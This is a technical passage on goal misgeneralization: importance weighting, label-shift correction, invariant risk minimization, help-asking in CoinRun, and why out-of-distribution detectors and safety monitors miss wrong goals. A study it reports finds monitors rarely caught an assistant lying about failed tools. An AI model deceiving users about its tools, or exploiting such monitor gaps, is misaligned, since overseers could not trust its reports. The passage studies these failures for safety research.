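At the junction with the fixed door, levels with the coin on the left get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the others get 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The door-follower fails only when the coin is on the left, so weighting raises its training error from 1% to 0.01 × 50 = 50%. A coin-follower that fails 1% of the time on both kinds of level has an error of 1% with or without weights. Weighting therefore distinguishes two policies that have the same unweighted training error.

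The estimate depends heavily on the few training levels with the coin on the left. With 10,000 training levels, the door-follower's weighted error is usually between 40% and 60%. With 100, there is a 37% chance that none has the coin on the left, in which case the weighted error is zero. If the training distribution never puts the coin on the left, the weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined. Most documented cases of goal misgeneralization are of this last kind.

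Even when the weights exist, they may not change what a large neural network learns. Byrd and Lipton point out that a simple model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. A large network can avoid this trade-off by fitting every training example. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights' strong early effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, networks trained with 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

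Penalising large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same, except that L2 regularization helped only when the training data were balanced between classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the effect fades.

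Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than inputs, but the two are equivalent at the junction with the fixed door, because each correct turn goes with a single view. The fading of the weights' effect would do little harm there, because a network that turns correctly in every training level, including those with the coin on the left, isn't following the door, whatever the weights were. In CoinRun, however, a network could fit a few unusual levels by memorising their backgrounds and still run to the right everywhere else. Its weighted training error would be zero, so the weights would have no error left to correct.

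*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates the weights from a learned representation instead of the raw input. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. However, if a network at the junction has learned to represent only the door's side, every level looks the same, so every weight is 1 and the method has no effect.

### Correcting for the mix of labels

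Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. One week in January, the model reports it in 5% of patients. The true rate may not be 5%, because the model makes mistakes, but under label shift we can work it out. P(X|Y) stays the same, so the model makes each kind of mistake as often as before:

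P_dep(output) = Σ P_train(output | label) × P_dep(label)

The sum is over the possible labels. We get the left side by running the model on unlabelled deployment inputs, and the first factor on the right from the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often each output occurs with each true label. The only unknowns are the label probabilities in deployment, so we can solve for them.

Suppose a classifier at the junction predicts the coin's side and is right 90% of the time, whichever side the coin is on. In deployment, it predicts "left" in half of the levels. If s is the true share of levels with the coin on the left, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.5, so s = 0.5. Dividing by the training share of 0.01 gives a weight of 50, the same as before, because covariate shift and label shift coincide here.

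Designers can also adjust the model's predictions without changing the model. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes the standard method, which multiplies each label's predicted probability by P_dep(label)/P_train(label) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier fever example, the share of infected patients fell from 50% to 10%. For a patient with a fever, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "infected" and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for "uninfected", so the adjusted chance of infection is 50%, which is correct.

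Both calculations need every deployment label to occur in training. Otherwise the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and nobody knows what the model outputs on examples with the missing label. So neither calculation works for the multiple-choice experiment in which the correct training answer was always A.

Lipton and colleagues also require an invertible confusion matrix, which roughly means that different labels must lead to different patterns of output. The door-follower fails this condition when the door is fixed, because it always turns right. Its turns carry no information about the coin, so the designers would need a separate classifier.

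With the moving door, the matrix is invertible, but the change is no longer a label shift. The door-follower turns right in half of the levels in both training and deployment, so the equation correctly estimates that the coin is still on the right half of the time. Every weight is therefore 1, although the door-follower fails in half of the deployment levels.

### New labels and several environments

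Heiser and colleagues say concept shift is hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way. Adapting requires information about the new relation, and labels from deployment are the most direct source. At the junction, ten labelled deployment levels have a 99.9% chance of including at least one with the coin on the left. But retraining on such examples doesn't always remove the proxy, as the multiple-choice experiment showed.

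Another source is training data from several environments in which the relation already varies. The best-known method of this kind is invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Like the stable predictors described earlier, it relies on relations that don't change, but it doesn't need a causal graph.

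Suppose that, at the junction with the moving door, the coin is on the door's side in 99% of levels in one training environment and 90% in another. If the representation keeps only the door's side, the best estimate of P(coin on the right | door on the right) is 0.99 in the first environment and 0.90 in the second. No single predictor is best in both, so the method rejects the door's side. It accepts the coin's side, which gives a probability of 1 in both. The method rejects the door's side only if the predictor outputs probabilities. If the predictor outputs just a turn, "go to the door" is the best door-based rule in both environments, so the method accepts the door's side too. Even with probabilities, it accepts the door's side if the door is next to the coin in every level of both environments.

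Ordinary training on the pooled levels could also find the coin, since the coin predicts the correct turn perfectly and the door doesn't. Invariant risk minimization helps more when the stable feature is the noisier one. In Arjovsky and colleagues' demonstration, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its training label better than its shape did. In the usual examples of goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the agent can see the coin, so this advantage matters less.

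In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the method with many others on image datasets and found that none clearly beat ordinary training on pooled data when all were tuned with equal care. The same year, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that the method can fail even in a simple linear setting unless there are more environments than unstable features. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) survey more than 82 studies of causal methods. They say it remains largely unverified whether deep networks trained in these ways learn causes or just stable correlations. They also warn that enforcing invariance too strictly can remove real differences between patient groups that matter for diagnosis.

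### Random coins in 2% of levels

The simplest remedy is to change the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end of test levels, and separately how often it died or got stuck in training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced this further. The standard levels already varied greatly in layout, but that variety hadn't prevented the failure.

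Covariate shift explains part of this. The training data give information about coins away from the end only if some levels place the coin randomly. But this would be equally true if the share of such levels were 0.001%, so the category doesn't predict that 2% is enough. Levels with the coin away from the end are 50 times as common in testing as in the 2% training mix, coincidentally the same ratio as at the junction. Importance weighting would give them a weight of 50, but Langosco and colleagues got their improvement without weights. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are also covariate shifts, and the share needed there varied with the task and was usually smaller for regret-based training.

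Concept shift is a worse guide. If X is the end of the level, adding the random coins lowers the chance that the coin is there from 100% to about 98%. Judged by P(Y|X), the training distribution has hardly moved toward the test distribution, so we would expect little improvement. Label shift, with the coin's position as Y, has the same limitation as covariate shift. We can use it to tell when a correction is possible, but not how many examples a network needs. That number depends on how strongly the learning method favours the proxy, and none of the categories refers to either.

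### Asking for help in CoinRun

If training hasn't removed the proxy, an agent might still recognise an unusual situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second agent, the expert, with coins in random places. They ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action for that step.

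Some of the rules for asking for help used the agent's uncertainty. For example, the agent asked when its most likely action had an unusually low probability compared with training. Five rules of this type all did better than no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin on the way. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better for the same amount of help.

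Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep-SVDD, an established method that scores how far an observation lies from those seen in training. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty rules when they applied it to the screen images. When they applied it to the agent's internal representation, it did about as well as asking at random, and they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

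Trinh and colleagues also trained two rules directly on the test levels, which designers usually can't do, to see how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than the others. One rule received the screen image, and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received the first agent's internal representation, and asked for help less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. They suggest that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin, which would also explain why the uncertainty rules didn't react to it.

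Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, then under submission, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked. Neither Deep-SVDD nor an ensemble beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best, asking when the most likely action has a low probability and asking with a fixed probability at each step. Average returns in the summary's plot range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, a difference of about 14 coins per 100 levels.

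The fixed-probability rule is the random baseline that did well in the earlier study. The low-probability rule did poorly in that study but well in the follow-up, possibly because the longer handover gives an expert who takes over at the far wall time to go back for the coin.

Asking at random works because the chance of having asked grows with time. If the agent asks with 1% probability at each step, it has asked at least once in 39% of cases after 50 steps and in 87% after 200. It therefore gets help mostly in long levels, and in CoinRun a long level is a fair sign that the agent has missed the coin. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. At the junction, the agent makes a single turn, so it would lose the coin before it had any such evidence.

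*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all performed far worse than the best possible rule. To choose a rule before deployment, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues test the candidates on a weakened agent, trained on fewer tasks, with the fully trained agent as its expert. Training on fewer tasks makes the weakened agent less competent, but there is no reason to expect it to acquire the proxy goal that matters in deployment. The test is therefore probably better preparation for capability failures than for goal misgeneralization.

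### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong goals

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a situation with the training data, so it does not measure whether the agent has the wrong goal. Suppose a detector at the junction flags levels with the coin on the left because they were rare in training. It flags the same half of the deployment levels whichever policy is in use. Every flag marks an error if the agent is a door-follower, but is a false alarm if the agent is a coin-follower.

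Signals from the agent itself can instead miss the failure. The door-follower turns toward the door with probability 1 in every level, so it never appears uncertain. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on ordinary classifiers, gives a similar example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane. A detector that uses the agent's internal representation can't react to a coin that the representation leaves out. An ensemble flags inputs on which several trained models disagree, so it won't flag the failure if they all follow the door.

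The difference also shows up in language models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour excluded from its training data. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Monitor | Bad behaviour caught, on average | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
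|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 38.8% | 0% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 37.1% | 0% |
| Classifier with a detector based on internal activations | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |
| Classifier with two detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The detectors helped, but they also flagged nearly everything in Swahili. None of the monitors caught more than 3% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about a tool that had failed or didn't exist. The ensemble did no better than a single classifier because its members' outputs were highly correlated. Feng and colleagues also trained on more kinds of bad behaviour, which improved detection of some unseen kinds but not most.

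Training can make agents better at asking for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), language models learned from 120 tasks to ask a person about ambiguities they couldn't resolve alone. Training on database queries also improved how well models asked for help in software engineering tasks, and vice versa. The reward depended on asking useful questions, which encouraged the models to look for missing information, but a door-follower isn't missing information of this kind because it can see the door.

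The designers would like to detect something closer to what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals fit the training data equally well. Detecting it means finding which rewards fit that data and checking whether they favor different turns in the current level. This check would raise an alarm if the coin and the door were on opposite sides of the junction, but not just because the background was unfamiliar.

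Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to do almost as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks whenever its current state is too different from those it knows. The proof assumes that the agent can measure this difference exactly, and that what it has learned in one state carries over to similar ones. Two images of the junction that differ only in the position of a small coin are almost identical pixel by pixel, but require opposite turns. A suitable measure would have to treat them as very different, and an agent that learned to follow the door has had little reason to learn such a measure.
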